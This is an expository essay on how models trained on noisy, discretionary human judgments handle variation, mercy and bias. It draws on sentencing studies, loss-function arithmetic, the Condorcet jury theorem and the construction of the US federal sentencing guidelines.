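# What models learn from human judgments that are noisy and discretionary

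## What a model learns when its teachers disagree

Engineers can train a machine learning model on people's past decisions so that it gives a decision for a new case. The training data might be court records, which pair the facts of a case with the judge's sentence, or parole files, which pair a prisoner's history with release or refusal. Companies that build chatbots collect such data by paying annotators to pick the better of two answers. The wider aim, which researchers call value learning, is to infer what people value from their choices, ratings or decisions.

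The people behind those records often disagree. An Econlib review of a book on the subject describes a 1977 survey in which 47 judges recommended sentences for the same burglary, ranging from thirty days and a $100 fine to five years in prison. A model trained on such answers receives them all together, with nothing to indicate which were considered and which were careless.

An English murder case from 1949 shows why it can be hard to infer the reasons for a judgment from its outcome. A woman named Duffy killed her violent and abusive husband after a quarrel, once he had gone to bed. The appeal court upheld her conviction because she had not suffered the sudden loss of self-control required for a plea of provocation. The jury had nevertheless recommended mercy. Her death sentence was commuted to life imprisonment, and she left prison in under three years. In *Mercy*, Tasioulas (2003) interprets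 the recommendation as the jury's response to the plight of a battered woman. Someone who knew only the charge, the verdict and the time served could not distinguish that response from a clerical oddity or a jury's general dislike of hanging.

### Noise, bias and discretion

Much of the vocabulary for such disagreement comes from *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021). Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, such as when two doctors give identical patients different diagnoses, or two judges in the same courthouse give different sentences for the same crime.

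In their summary of *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish three kinds of noise by imagining that Judge A and Judge B each sentence the same ten offenders. If A's sentences are longer on average than B's, the difference is level noise, which arises because some judges are harsher overall. The two will also rank the ten offenders differently. B may be milder overall but give a longer sentence than A to a repeat offender, or to one whose victim was especially vulnerable. This is pattern noise, which arises because judges weigh the features of cases differently. Occasion noise is variation within a single judge, who gives a case one sentence when she is rested and another when she is tired or in a hurry.

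Bias here means an error that many judges share. Averaging reduces noise but not bias, and training on many decisions is largely a way of averaging them. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books review of the book, overall squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose the right sentence for a burglary is 18 months, judges give 24 on average, and their individual sentences scatter around 24 with a standard deviation of 12. A single judge's expected squared error is 6² + 12², or 180. Averaging the sentences of a hundred judges whose scatter is independent reduces it to 6² + 12²/100, or about 37. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the six-month bias the judges share, which adding more judges would not reduce. Sunstein (2022) accordingly concludes in *Governing by Algorithm* that algorithms eliminate noise but can also perpetuate discrimination already present in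 their inputs.

Discretion is the authority to decide by one's own judgment within limits set by rules. As Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) note in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, its defenders long argued that it lets judges account for the circumstances of each case. Discretion is therefore meant to produce some variation, which counts as noise only if it is unwanted. Pattern noise is hard to classify because, as Sibony and Sunstein grant, it reflects the values, preferences and tastes of individuals. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) call variation indispensable in certain settings because it can carry information about people's moral stances and life experience, though people may want consistency in other settings.

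A judge who is harsher on people who rob the elderly may hold a considered view that her colleagues lack, but a defendant randomly assigned to her is still unlucky. Statistics can't determine whether her view counts as noise, because that depends on whether a sentence is supposed to express the judgment of one judge or of the whole court.

### Equity and mercy

There are two distinct reasons to depart from a rule, and a model can lose either of them. The older is equity, which Aristotle describes in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argues that every law is general, but that no general statement can be correct about some things. Legislators therefore write laws for the usual case, knowing that these laws will sometimes be wrong. When a law's wording fits a case badly, Aristotle thinks we should decide the case as the legislator would have if he had been present. He compares this to the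 leaden rule that builders on Lesbos used, a measuring strip soft enough to bend to the shape of each stone.

Equity in this sense is a kind of justice, because it corrects the written rule to give the offender the sentence they deserve. Ransome (2008) points out in *Above the Sceptred Sway* that a close look at a crime may show it to be worse than the general rule allows for, so equity can in principle increase a sentence too. Tasioulas explains that courts nonetheless use equity mostly to reduce punishment because people are entitled to know in advance what punishment they face, and a reduction does not violate that entitlement.

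Mercy is giving less punishment than is deserved or prescribed, out of concern for the person. In *Equity and Mercy*, Nussbaum (1993) connects it to equity through the Greek word *epieikeia*, which she takes to cover both. Her argument, as Ransome presents it, begins with an archaic idea of retribution in which a harm calls for an equal harm in return, regardless of who did it or why. Under this idea, Oedipus counts as a parricide even though he didn't know the man he killed was his father. Equity corrects this by considering motive and circumstance. A judge who reads each case closely, as one reads a novel, sees how many obstacles the offender faced and becomes inclined to leniency. Nussbaum accepts that classifying offences carefully is only better justice, and that mercy has to involve "a gentleness going beyond due proportion, even to the deliberate offender".

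Ransome thinks the last step fails because justice requires a judge to impose the punishment a wrongdoer deserves. A judge who shows mercy by imposing less is therefore unjust, and violates the duty that defines the office. When the circumstances call for a lighter sentence, Ransome argues, equity already requires it, so mercy is unnecessary.

A related objection is that mercy to one defendant can be unfair to others. The philosopher Alwynne Smart, whose 1968 article Ransome discusses, held that mercy is inappropriate when it discriminates unfairly against people in relevantly similar cases who receive none. Ross Harrison, whom Tasioulas answers, argued more generally that the state must treat like cases alike and that mercy lets it treat them differently.

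Tasioulas replies that mercy has recurring grounds. He draws four from legal practice: a deprived upbringing, circumstances that made it unusually hard to obey the law, a grave misfortune that full punishment would make cruelly worse, and sincere repentance. The case of an offender with such a ground is not like the case of one without it. This answers the charge that mercy is arbitrary, but not the complaint about equality. Tasioulas recognizes that if a ground permits mercy without requiring it, two offenders with the same ground may properly receive different sentences. English judges have described at least one kind of leniency as optional in this way. In *Bernard*, the Court of Appeal held that a court may reduce the sentence of a seriously ill offender "as an act of mercy in the exceptional circumstances of a particular case". The court expressly declined to make this a general principle,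 whereas a training program fits only general patterns.

### Fitting a function to decisions

As Ludwig and Mullainathan describe it, a training program takes a set of pairs (*x*, *y*) and a loss, which is a stated penalty for each wrong prediction, and searches for the function of *x* that predicts *y* with the smallest total penalty. Ordinary least-squares regression is an example. For courts, *x* is usually a short list of recorded facts such as age, charge and criminal history.

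Most tools now in American courts use those facts to predict what a defendant will do, such as commit another crime or miss a hearing, whereas a model of the judge predicts what the judge will decide. Rearrest is an observable event that provides a check on both a tool's predictions and a judge's decisions. A model of the judge, however, counts as correct whenever it matches the judge, even if the judge is wrong.

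*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) provides a notation for the information available to the judge and to the model. *X* stands for the recorded facts. *U* stands for unrecorded facts, which the judge can consider but the data lack, such as a show of remorse or a gang tattoo. *ε* stands for noise, such as the effect of fatigue. The paper uses this notation for predictions of reoffending, but it also applies to decisions. The judge's decision is *D* = *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), and the model has to approximate it with some *f*(*X*).

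Suppose many cases have the same recorded facts but different decisions. The function *f* returns the same answer for all of them because its only input is *X*. Call that answer *p* and the actual decisions *d*₁ to *d*ₙ. The loss determines the value of *p*.

With squared error, the program minimises the sum of (*dᵢ* − *p*)². The slope of that sum with respect to *p* is −2 times the sum of (*dᵢ* − *p*), which is zero when the deviations above *p* cancel those below, and this happens when *p* is the mean of the *dᵢ*.

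With absolute error, the program minimises the sum of |*dᵢ* − *p*|. Raising *p* by a day adds one day of error for every decision below it and removes one for every decision above it, so the sum is smallest when *p* is the median, with half the decisions on each side.

If each prediction counts only as right or wrong, the best single answer is the most common decision, the mode. Many classifiers reach it in two steps. They first estimate a probability for each possible decision, using a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual decision. On average, this loss is smallest when the estimated probabilities equal the true frequencies. They then output the most likely label. A program can instead draw a decision at random according to the probabilities, much as chatbots usually pick their words.

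### A hundred burglars

Suppose judges sentence 100 burglars with identical records. Ninety receive 24 months in prison. The other ten each care for a sick child, and the judges send none of them to prison.

Philosophers would disagree about whether to call this mercy. Smart allowed for mercy that spares innocent people from suffering. Tasioulas holds that mercy must come from concern for the wrongdoer, so leniency purely for the child's sake would not be mercy. We will assume that the judges act from compassion for the parent, which makes their leniency mercy on his account. In either case, the motive can't be inferred from the sentence they impose.

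| Training method | Result if the child is unrecorded | Result if the child is recorded and such cases are plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (mean) | 21.6 months for all | None for carers, 24 months for the rest |
| Absolute error (median) | 24 months for all | None for carers, 24 months for the rest |
| Likeliest label (mode) | 24 months for all | None for carers, 24 months for the rest |
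| Random draw from estimated probabilities | For each burglar, a 10% chance of no prison | None for carers, 24 months for the rest |

The middle column shows how leniency is lost or misdirected. The judges forgave 240 months in total, 24 for each of ten carers. The mean keeps that total but spreads it over all hundred burglars, so each gets 2.4 months off. No judge imposed the resulting sentence of 21.6 months, and the carers, for whom the leniency was meant, go to prison for nearly the full term. The median and the mode remove the leniency altogether, so everyone gets 24 months. Like Aristotle's legislator, they provide for the usual case, but Aristotle expected somebody to correct the result afterwards. Random drawing preserves the proportion of burglars who avoid prison, but among a hundred new burglars with ten carers, the ten who avoid prison will on average include only one carer.

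These outcomes also depend on how common the ground for leniency is. If 51 of the burglars had been caring for sick children, the median and the mode would both have been no prison for anyone.

Recording the child's illness gives carers and other burglars different values of *X*, so the model can make different predictions for them. But it still needs enough carers to learn from. A flexible function can overfit, which means fitting every accident in its training data, and the usual protections against this reduce the influence of small groups on its predictions. One common protection pulls each group's average towards the overall average, as if the group contained some extra, ordinary cases. With ten imaginary cases at the overall mean of 21.6 months, the model would predict 19.6 months for a lone carer, 10.8 if there were ten carers, and about 2 if there were a hundred. Such a model can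 barely distinguish a ground for mercy that comes up once in a court's history from a clerical error. Grounds for mercy are varied, and no court will see a hundred cases like one of Tasioulas's examples, a father who fails to fit the smoke detectors that the law requires and then loses his whole family in a fire.

Optional mercy is even harder to learn. Suppose that 25 of the hundred burglars care for a sick child, that the records include this, and that judges spare ten of the 25 prison as an act of mercy while the other fifteen serve 24 months. The mean for carers is 14.4 months, which again nobody received, and the median and mode are 24. The model has all the facts about the burglars but still can't represent what the judges did, because they were permitted to show mercy, not required to, and a function of the facts can't express that permission. The model could instead give every carer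 a fixed discount or spare carers at random.

Some mercy never reaches the data. *The Morality of Mercy* lists the governor's pardon and the prosecutor's "wink and a nod" as institutional forms of mercy, alongside leniency from judges. If prosecutors had quietly dropped the ten carers' cases, the sentencing data would show only ninety burglars sentenced to 24 months, with no exceptions for a model to learn. In Duffy's case, the data would record a death sentence.

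The same file could result if none of the hundred burglars had a sick child or any other dependant, and ten of them happened to appear before a judge in an unusually good mood, who let them go. It would hold a hundred identical records, with ninety sentences of 24 months and ten of none. Every method in the table would give the same result as before, and so would any other method, because the data are the same. In the notation above, *U* and *ε* affect the model only through *D*, and their effect on *D* is the same here.

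We would want different things from the model in each court. If the leniency came from mood, the median is a good choice, because returning 24 months for everyone removes an accidental difference. If it came from compassion for a parent, the same output removes the one thing the judges did with particular care. No choice of loss is right for both courts, and we can't tell from the data which court produced it.

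There is some evidence that a judge's mood affects decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a finding by Eren and Mocan that Louisiana judges impose sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team suffers an upset loss, with a larger effect among judges who studied there. This complicates the obvious remedy of recording more about each case. A model given family circumstances can learn how a sick child affects decisions, but a model given hearing dates can also learn the effect of football losses. The football effect would be an artifact, meaning a regularity in the decisions that no one would defend as a reason for them. Training treats both effects the same way, so someone has to decide, on grounds outside the data, which regularities count as reasons.

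Having judges hear the same cases again would help to tell the two courts apart. If the same judge heard the same burglar a month later, with no memory of the first hearing, the mood would probably have passed, but the child would still be sick. Persistent disagreement, which remains when the same people judge the same case again, is better evidence of a reason than a single odd sentence is, although a settled prejudice would persist too. Ordinary court files contain each case only once, so they can't show whether a disagreement persists.

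A model of the judge can thus hold four different things, often mixed together, and each calls for its own question.

- A principle is a link between recorded facts and decisions that the judges would defend as a reason. Does the model's answer change when such a fact changes, and stay put when an irrelevant one does?
- An average may match no decision that anyone made. Would any of the judges stand behind the sentence the model gives?
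- A shared bias passes through every loss function intact. Is there some standard other than the judges' own decisions that could expose it?
- An exception, whether of equity or of mercy, belongs to particular people. Does the model's leniency reach the people who had the ground for it?

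## Judges who sentenced the same files, alone and in council

A court record contains one judge's decision in each case, so when two sentences differ, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the judges or the cases. In the 1970s, researchers in the United States avoided this problem by giving many federal judges the same files. In the notation above, every judge had the same recorded facts *X*, and none had any unrecorded facts *U*. Any variation in their sentences had to come from the judges, either because they applied different rules or because of noise.

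### Fifty judges and thirty files

In 1974, the judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ran one such experiment, largely on themselves. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes how fifty trial judges received up to thirty presentence reports over six weeks and wrote down the sentence they would impose in each case. A presentence report is a probation officer's account of the crime and of the offender's record, family and work. The first twenty were real reports on familiar kinds of case, with names and dates changed. The table shows the range of sentences for five of these, leaving out fines and any supervision added to a prison term.

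| Offence | Most severe | Median | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate lending and tax offences | 20 years | 10 years | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Theft from an interstate shipment | 7½ years | 3 years | 4 years' probation |
| Illegal entry | 3 years | 3 months | Suspended if the offender left the country |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

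These ranges reflect disagreement among many judges, not just a few eccentric ones. In each of the first two cases, at least six judges gave 15 years or more and at least six gave five years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to imprison the offender at all. They still disagreed in 12 cases after Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each.

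Level noise, the consistent difference between harsh and mild judges, played a minor part in the disparity. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges in thirteen cases, from 1 for the most severe sentence to 50 for the least. Twenty-nine judges had an average rank within three places of the middle, but 26 of them were among the ten most severe in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. Only two judges were consistently severe and one consistently lenient. The rest of the disparity was pattern noise or occasion noise, which the experiment could not separate because each judge saw each file once.

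Sentencing on paper has no consequences, and Partridge and Eldridge accept that the judges probably took less care than usual. A few gave unlawful sentences. But sentences varied about as much among judges with more than five years' experience who were sentencing for offences they saw regularly, which suggests that carelessness was not the main cause.

### Sixteen cases for 208 judges

A national survey followed in 1979, while Congress was considering a commission to write sentencing guidelines. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports interviews with 264 federal judges, 208 of whom were included in the main analysis. Each judge sentenced offenders in 16 invented cases, eight bank robberies and eight frauds. Each case consisted of seven facts, such as the offender's age and record, the amount of money involved, and whether the offender was a principal or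 an accomplice. Clancy and colleagues varied these facts in a balanced way across the cases so they could estimate each one's effect separately.

In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report that the average prison term was seven years, and that two randomly chosen judges differed on the same case by more than three and a half years on average. They suggest that so much noise could count as a violation of equal treatment under the law.

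Clancy and colleagues divided the variance in prison terms by source. Differences between the cases accounted for 45 percent, and differences between the judges' average sentences, called level noise, accounted for 21 percent. The other 34 percent came from interactions, mostly because a fact influenced some judges more than others. Interactions between the judges and six particular facts, called pattern noise, made up 22.8 percent of the total variance. By this measure, level noise and pattern noise were about equal.

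About half of the pattern noise, 11.7 of the 22.8 points, came from differences in how the judges weighed the type of offence. On average, the judges gave robbers five and a half years more than fraudsters, but they disagreed widely about how large that gap should be. The offender's record contributed another 4.8 points. Age, role in the crime, the amount of money, and whether the offender pleaded guilty or went to trial contributed the rest.

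Level noise mattered more here than in the Second Circuit. One reason may be that the sample was national, and southern judges gave substantially heavier sentences than others.

### How much of the disagreement was principle?

Some apparent pattern noise is bound to be chance, since even a judge who sentenced at random would seem to weigh some fact unusually. The amount can be estimated roughly from the survey's figures. Sixteen cases allow fifteen independent comparisons, one for each of the six facts and nine others. Interactions outside the six facts make up about 11 percent of the variance, or roughly 1.2 percent for each of the nine other comparisons. If chance contributed as much to each of the six facts, it would explain about 7 of the 22.8 points. It could explain the whole pattern in age, role and plea, but very little of the pattern in the type of offence. About 15 points would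 remain for differences that a judge maintained from one case to the next.

Those differences could reflect different principles. Clancy and colleagues asked each judge to name the main goal of the sentence in four of the cases, choosing from deterring others, deterring this offender, rehabilitation, incapacitation (keeping the offender from committing more crimes) and retribution. A majority chose the same goal in only three of the 16 cases. In half the cases, judges who aimed at incapacitation gave significantly longer prison terms, while those who aimed at rehabilitation tended to give shorter ones. But the judges named their goals after choosing the sentence, so some may have picked a goal to justify it.

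Judges' principles may also explain some level noise. In a smaller group of 116 judges, about 40 percent of the variation in average prison terms was associated with their region and their views, including political ideology and opinions on what punishment achieves. A judge who is harsh in every case because she thinks prison deters crime has a reason for her harshness, but she could not justify a sentence to a defendant by citing her region.

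Judges also disagree because they measure punishment on different scales. Clancy and colleagues found that judges differed greatly in how severe they considered the same combination of prison, supervision and fine. Two judges may therefore agree about how bad a crime is but give different prison terms because only one of them considers three years a long time. A model trained on the terms alone would treat this as a disagreement about the crime.

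The Second Circuit experiment provides some evidence that differences of principle do not play a large role in judges' disagreements over sentences. For ten further files, Partridge and Eldridge gave half the judges one version and half another that differed in a single fact. In three of these cases, they also asked what the judge would have done if some other fact had been different. In one case that had gone to trial, 19 of 47 judges said they would have reduced the sentence for a guilty plea, while 24 would have changed nothing. Many of the judges who would have given a discount in this case would not have done so in another, so the split does not seem to reflect a consistent disagreement about whether to reward pleas. Partridge and Eldridge could not explain the difference between the cases, and concluded that settling whether to reward pleas would do little to narrow the range of sentences.

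They nevertheless warned against calling the judges irrational. Each judge, they wrote, might be able to explain all his sentences rationally and consistently, though no single explanation would cover all the judges. The data allow this possibility, but the experiment could not confirm it. Asking the judges to sentence the same files again some months later would have begun to test it, but neither study did so. Their figures therefore set an upper limit on how much of the variation could come from differences in principle, but don't show how much did.

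Kahneman's essay treats the disagreement as a malfunction. It says the 16 cases contained only relevant information, so one might have expected judges to agree closely. The University of Cambridge's Institute of Criminology takes a similar view in its account of newer research by Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett, who also found that judges differed wildly on identical cases. The Institute defines noise as unsystematic variation and calls it as unjust as systemic bias. That definition does not fit the 1979 survey well, because much of the disagreement there was systematic within each judge.

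*The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021), a post on the legal blog Simple Justice, complains that "noise" is too common and unspecific a word for this technical meaning, though it grants that the underlying point is valuable. Clancy and colleagues raise a more substantial worry about their own method, which is that seven facts are fewer than a real judge would have, and judges might agree more if they knew more. They answer that judges and parole officials in earlier research relied on only about five factors. The Second Circuit judges had full presentence reports and still disagreed widely, so short descriptions can't fully explain the disagreement.

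The short descriptions left out nearly everything that might have moved a judge to mercy. None of the seven facts concerned a deprived childhood, an illness, a dependent child or remorse, although a guilty plea can suggest remorse. The survey's 22.8 percent figure therefore measures how judges disagree about ordinary grounds for punishment and gives almost no information about mercy.

### Sentencing councils

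If judges disagree because each decides alone, conferring could reduce the disagreement. Four federal trial courts tried this through sentencing councils, including the courts in Brooklyn and Chicago, which set theirs up in the early 1960s. Before a meeting, each judge read the presentence report and wrote down a recommended sentence. The judges then compared recommendations and discussed the case. The judge responsible for the case still chose the sentence and could ignore the others' advice.

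The judges wrote their recommendations before conferring, so researchers could compare their disagreement before and after each discussion. Diamond and Zeisel (1975), in *Sentencing Councils*, made this comparison in Chicago and Brooklyn and found that the councils reduced disparity by only about 10 percent.

The main reason is probably that most sentences did not change. In Brooklyn in 1973, the responsible judge changed his initial recommendation in 42 percent of cases. Suppose that three judges' recommendations scatter independently around the court's average for a case. If the responsible judge always adopted the average of the three, the standard deviation of the final sentences would fall by 42 percent, since averaging three independent numbers divides it by √3. If he did so in only 42 percent of cases, chosen at random, and ignored his colleagues in the rest, it would fall by about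 15 percent. A reduction of 10 percent suggests that even judges who changed their minds usually moved only part of the way toward the average. They may have been slower to abandon a number they had already put in writing.

Councils might still have had a gradual effect, by teaching judges to approach cases in the same way. The Second Circuit experiment allows a check on this, because the ten Brooklyn judges who took part had each sat in councils for at least two years but sentenced the experimental files alone. Their sentences still differed widely. In the illegal entry case, one judge imposed three years in prison and another only unsupervised probation.

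The Federal Judicial Center's *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981) examined about 8,500 actual sentences from before and after councils began in Chicago, Detroit and Brooklyn. It used Philadelphia, which had no council, for comparison, and divided the results into thirty categories by court, crime and type of sentencing decision.

| Court | Disparity fell | No change | Disparity rose |
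|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Detroit | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Brooklyn | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| All three | 7 | 15 | 8 |

These results do not necessarily contradict Diamond and Zeisel, who measured how sentences changed between the recommendation and the decision. A council can bring a judge closer to his colleagues in a single case and still leave their disagreement over the years unchanged or even worse.

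The Federal Judicial Center suggested that judges in the two cities wanted different things from their councils. Chicago's judges wanted to reach a consensus and could hear from all their colleagues. Brooklyn's judges met in councils of three, went through many cases quickly while other judges waited their turn, and showed little concern when they failed to agree. Meeting under those conditions may only make judges more aware of how they differ. The researchers offered this explanation tentatively because they had studied only three courts and had no proper control group.

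Phillips (1980), in *Sentencing Councils in the Federal Courts*, concludes more broadly from the same three courts that disparity may result from differing beliefs among judges and not from a lack of communication. Phillips did the initial research for the Center's review, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it does bear on whether the judges disagreed on principle. If one judge had overlooked a fact, hearing it from a colleague should have changed his mind. A disagreement that remains after discussion is more likely to reflect a settled view, which may be a considered principle or a prejudice.

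### Averaging judges who make the same mistakes

Judges' decisions can also be pooled without their consent, by averaging them or training a model on them. How much this helps depends on whether the judges' errors are independent. The earlier calculation with a hundred judges assumed they were.

Let each of *n* judges make errors with variance σ², and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. If *r* is 0, one judge's error on a case gives no indication of another's, and if *r* is 1, they always make the same error. The sum of the errors contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of judges, so its variance is *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

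σ²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving *r*σ². The next table gives the standard deviation of the average when each judge's standard deviation is 12 months.

| Number of judges | Independent errors (*r* = 0) | Correlated errors (*r* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 3 | 6.9 months | 8.8 months |
| 10 | 3.8 months | 7.3 months |
| 100 | 1.2 months | 6.6 months |
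| No limit | 0 | 6.6 months |

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten judges gives most of the error reduction that averaging any number could. In the earlier burglary example, averaging a hundred such judges would leave an expected squared error of about 80, compared with 37 if their errors were independent.

Unlike bias, correlated errors change from case to case. A vivid paragraph in one presentence report might lead every judge to overestimate the danger an offender poses, while a dull report on another offender leads them all to underestimate it. The judges' average sentence over many cases could be right even though their average in each case was wrong. Discussion can also create correlation, because judges who have heard the same persuasive colleague are no longer independent. Pooling the recommendations council members wrote before meeting is therefore more informative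 than pooling their opinions afterwards.

### Majorities

When judges choose between two options, such as prison or probation, they can combine their decisions by voting. The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result on such votes in 1785. Suppose one option is correct and each voter independently has the same probability *p* of choosing it. If *p* is above one half, a majority of an odd number of voters is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability approaches 0.

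When each judge is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right 65 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time. When each judge is right 40 percent of the time, the vote of three is right 35 percent of the time and the vote of 101 is right 2 percent of the time.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet in sentencing. There has to be a correct answer, which is doubtful where judges disagree about the purpose of punishment. The judges must vote independently and according to their own opinion of the case. They must also be right more often than not, which they may not be when the case for mercy is unusual. If only 40 percent of judges would recognise an offender's misfortune as a ground for leniency, a larger panel is less likely to grant it. A model that returns the most common decision behaves like a very large panel.

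Voting creates another problem when a decision depends on more than one finding. Suppose three judges hear a case in which the court may show mercy only if the offender has suffered grave hardship and is remorseful.

| | Hardship? | Remorse? | Mercy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge applies the rule correctly to his own findings. Two of the three find hardship and two find remorse, so a majority finds that the offender meets each condition, but two deny mercy because only one judge finds both. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. The offender's sentence depends on whether the court votes on each ground or on the result.

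The choice matters more as the panel grows. Suppose that the offender really has suffered hardship and is remorseful, and that each judge has a 70 percent chance of recognising each fact, independently of the other. A single judge recognises both, and so grants mercy, 49 percent of the time. Because this is just below one half, Condorcet's theorem implies that adding judges makes mercy less likely when they vote on the result. Three judges grant it 48 percent of the time and 101 judges 42 percent. If they vote on each ground separately, three judges grant mercy 61 percent of the time, and 101 judges almost always do.

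Judges who vote on each ground separately can also grant mercy that the rule does not allow. Suppose the hardship is real but the remorse is feigned, and each judge has a 30 percent chance of misjudging each ground. Three judges wrongly grant mercy 17 percent of the time if they vote on the grounds, compared with 11 percent if they vote on the result. A model trained only on whether judges granted mercy lacks their separate findings, so it can reproduce the vote on the result but not the vote on the grounds.

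## The US federal sentencing guidelines, built from averages of past sentences

Congress responded to this disagreement among judges with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. The Act abolished parole for future federal offenders, so that they would serve most of the sentence the judge announced. It also created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write binding guidelines for judges. The Commission's seven members needed punishments for crimes under 688 statutes, and they took most of their starting points from the sentences judges were already giving. The guidelines that came into force in November 1987 were in effect a model of how judges sentenced, which statisticians fitted to past sentences and commissioners then edited by hand.

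### Why the Commission started from past practice

Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, worked on the reform for a Senate committee and then sat on the first Commission, as he recalled in *Federal Sentencing Guidelines Revisited* (1998). His earlier article, *The Federal Sentencing Guidelines and the Key Compromises upon Which They Rest* (1988), explains that the commissioners could not agree on a theory of punishment.

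Some advisers wanted the commissioners to rank crimes by seriousness and punish in proportion. But the commissioners ranked crimes differently, and Breyer worried that if they bargained over the order, each might win a heavy sentence for the crime he found most repugnant, raising punishments overall. Other advisers wanted sentences that would deter crime most efficiently, but they had no data linking small changes in punishment to changes in crime. The commission compromised by using average past sentences, which neither side had to defend as its own theory.

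The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Supplementary Report on the Initial Sentencing Guidelines and Policy Statements* (1987) gives a more principled defence. It argues that the distinctions judges and legislators have drawn over the years are ones the community has found important, either morally or for controlling crime. This is a reasonable defence of distinctions that most judges draw, such as punishing armed robbery more than unarmed robbery, but a weaker defence of the average sentences themselves, which could all be too high or too low. One commissioner, Paul Robinson, voted against the guidelines. In *Dissenting View of Commissioner Paul H. Robinson*, he objected that Congress had wanted a rational policy, not just a continuation of past practices.

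### From case files to averages

The courts' computer records covered every serious federal conviction since mid-1983, but they lacked many facts that matter in sentencing. The Commission therefore selected 11,000 people convicted in the year to September 1985 and asked the courts' probation service to complete a longer form on each. It received 10,500 forms, with the presentence reports attached. The Bureau of Prisons added the time each prisoner had served or would probably serve, because parole had made the announced sentence a poor indication of time served.

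The Commission planned separate rules for criminal records and guilty pleas, so the baseline its staff needed was the typical sentence of a first offender convicted at trial. Few such people existed, so the staff had to infer their sentences from everyone else's. They used maximum likelihood estimation, which gives each fact the weight that makes the observed sentences most probable.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission described the result as a composite picture that did not represent the criteria of any one judge. In its example, one judge might be lenient with drug users because he thinks their capacity is diminished, another might give them long terms to prevent further crimes, and a third might consider drug use irrelevant. A model that assigns drug use a single weight could set that weight near zero, even though two of the three judges consider drug use important.

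The main estimates of average sentences also excluded people who did not go to prison. The Commission published the proportion imprisoned beside each estimate, so readers can see how much difference this made.

| First offender convicted at trial | Share sent to prison | Typical term if imprisoned | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple embezzlement of less than $1,500 | 24% | 2 to 8 months | About 1 month |
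| Embezzling $5,000 from a bank | 33% | 4 to 10 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Robbing a bank of $5,000 | Nearly all | 37 to 46 months | About the same |

The omission hardly matters for bank robbers. For small embezzlers, the median and the most common outcome were both no prison, yet the headline figure was about five months. If the Commission's staff had treated the hundred burglars in the earlier example this way, they would have dropped the ten carers whom the judges spared prison and reported an average of 24 months. Only the column for the share imprisoned would have reflected the judges' leniency.

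Narrow ranges centred on the average of past sentences would produce fewer very lenient sentences, such as plain probation, and fewer very harsh ones, even if the average were perfectly accurate. The Commission acknowledged this effect and regarded it as the purpose of the guidelines.

### Where the commissioners overrode the averages

Some patterns in the data looked like artifacts. For example, judges had given considerably shorter sentences for robbing an individual than for robbing a bank, even after the staff adjusted for other relevant facts. The commissioners could find no persuasive reason for the difference, so they made little distinction between the two crimes in the guidelines.

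The data also contained differences that the law forbade the commissioners to copy. Breyer quotes testimony by a fellow commissioner, Ilene Nagel, that female bank robbers were likely to serve six months less than comparable men. Black bank robbers convicted in the South were likely to serve about thirteen months longer than comparable robbers convicted elsewhere. A program trained only to predict sentences would have used sex, race and region because they improved its predictions. The Act required the guidelines to be neutral about race and sex, and the commissioners left these factors out.

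Other changes were policy choices. Past sentences for embezzlement, fraud and tax evasion were much lighter than those for equivalent thefts, and many white-collar offenders had received only probation. The commissioners raised these sentences to match those for theft, which they lowered slightly. They also substantially raised sentences for murder, rape and aggravated assault. Congress had just passed severe minimum sentences for drug crimes, and these largely replaced the averages.

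Breyer discusses a case that a judge put to Congress, in which a woman embezzles $14,000, returns it, pleads guilty and seems unlikely to offend again. Under the new rules she could not ordinarily receive plain probation and would have to spend a month of evenings and weekends in custody. Breyer did not find this very severe. But by ending the old practice of sparing such offenders custody, the commissioners may have removed some considered leniency along with favouritism toward the middle class.

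### From a crime to a range

The guidelines turn the facts of a case into an offence level from 1 to 43, which measures the seriousness of the crime, and a criminal history category from I to VI, which measures the offender's record. For each of the 258 combinations, a table gives the range of months within which the judge may normally sentence. By law, the top of a range can exceed the bottom by no more than 25 percent or six months, whichever is greater.

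Breyer gives the example of an armed bank robbery. Robbery starts at level 18. Taking between $10,001 and $50,000 adds two levels, and displaying a gun adds three, for a total of 23. The robber has already served a prison sentence of more than thirteen months, which gives him three criminal history points and puts him in category II. The sentencing range for level 23 and category II is 51 to 63 months.

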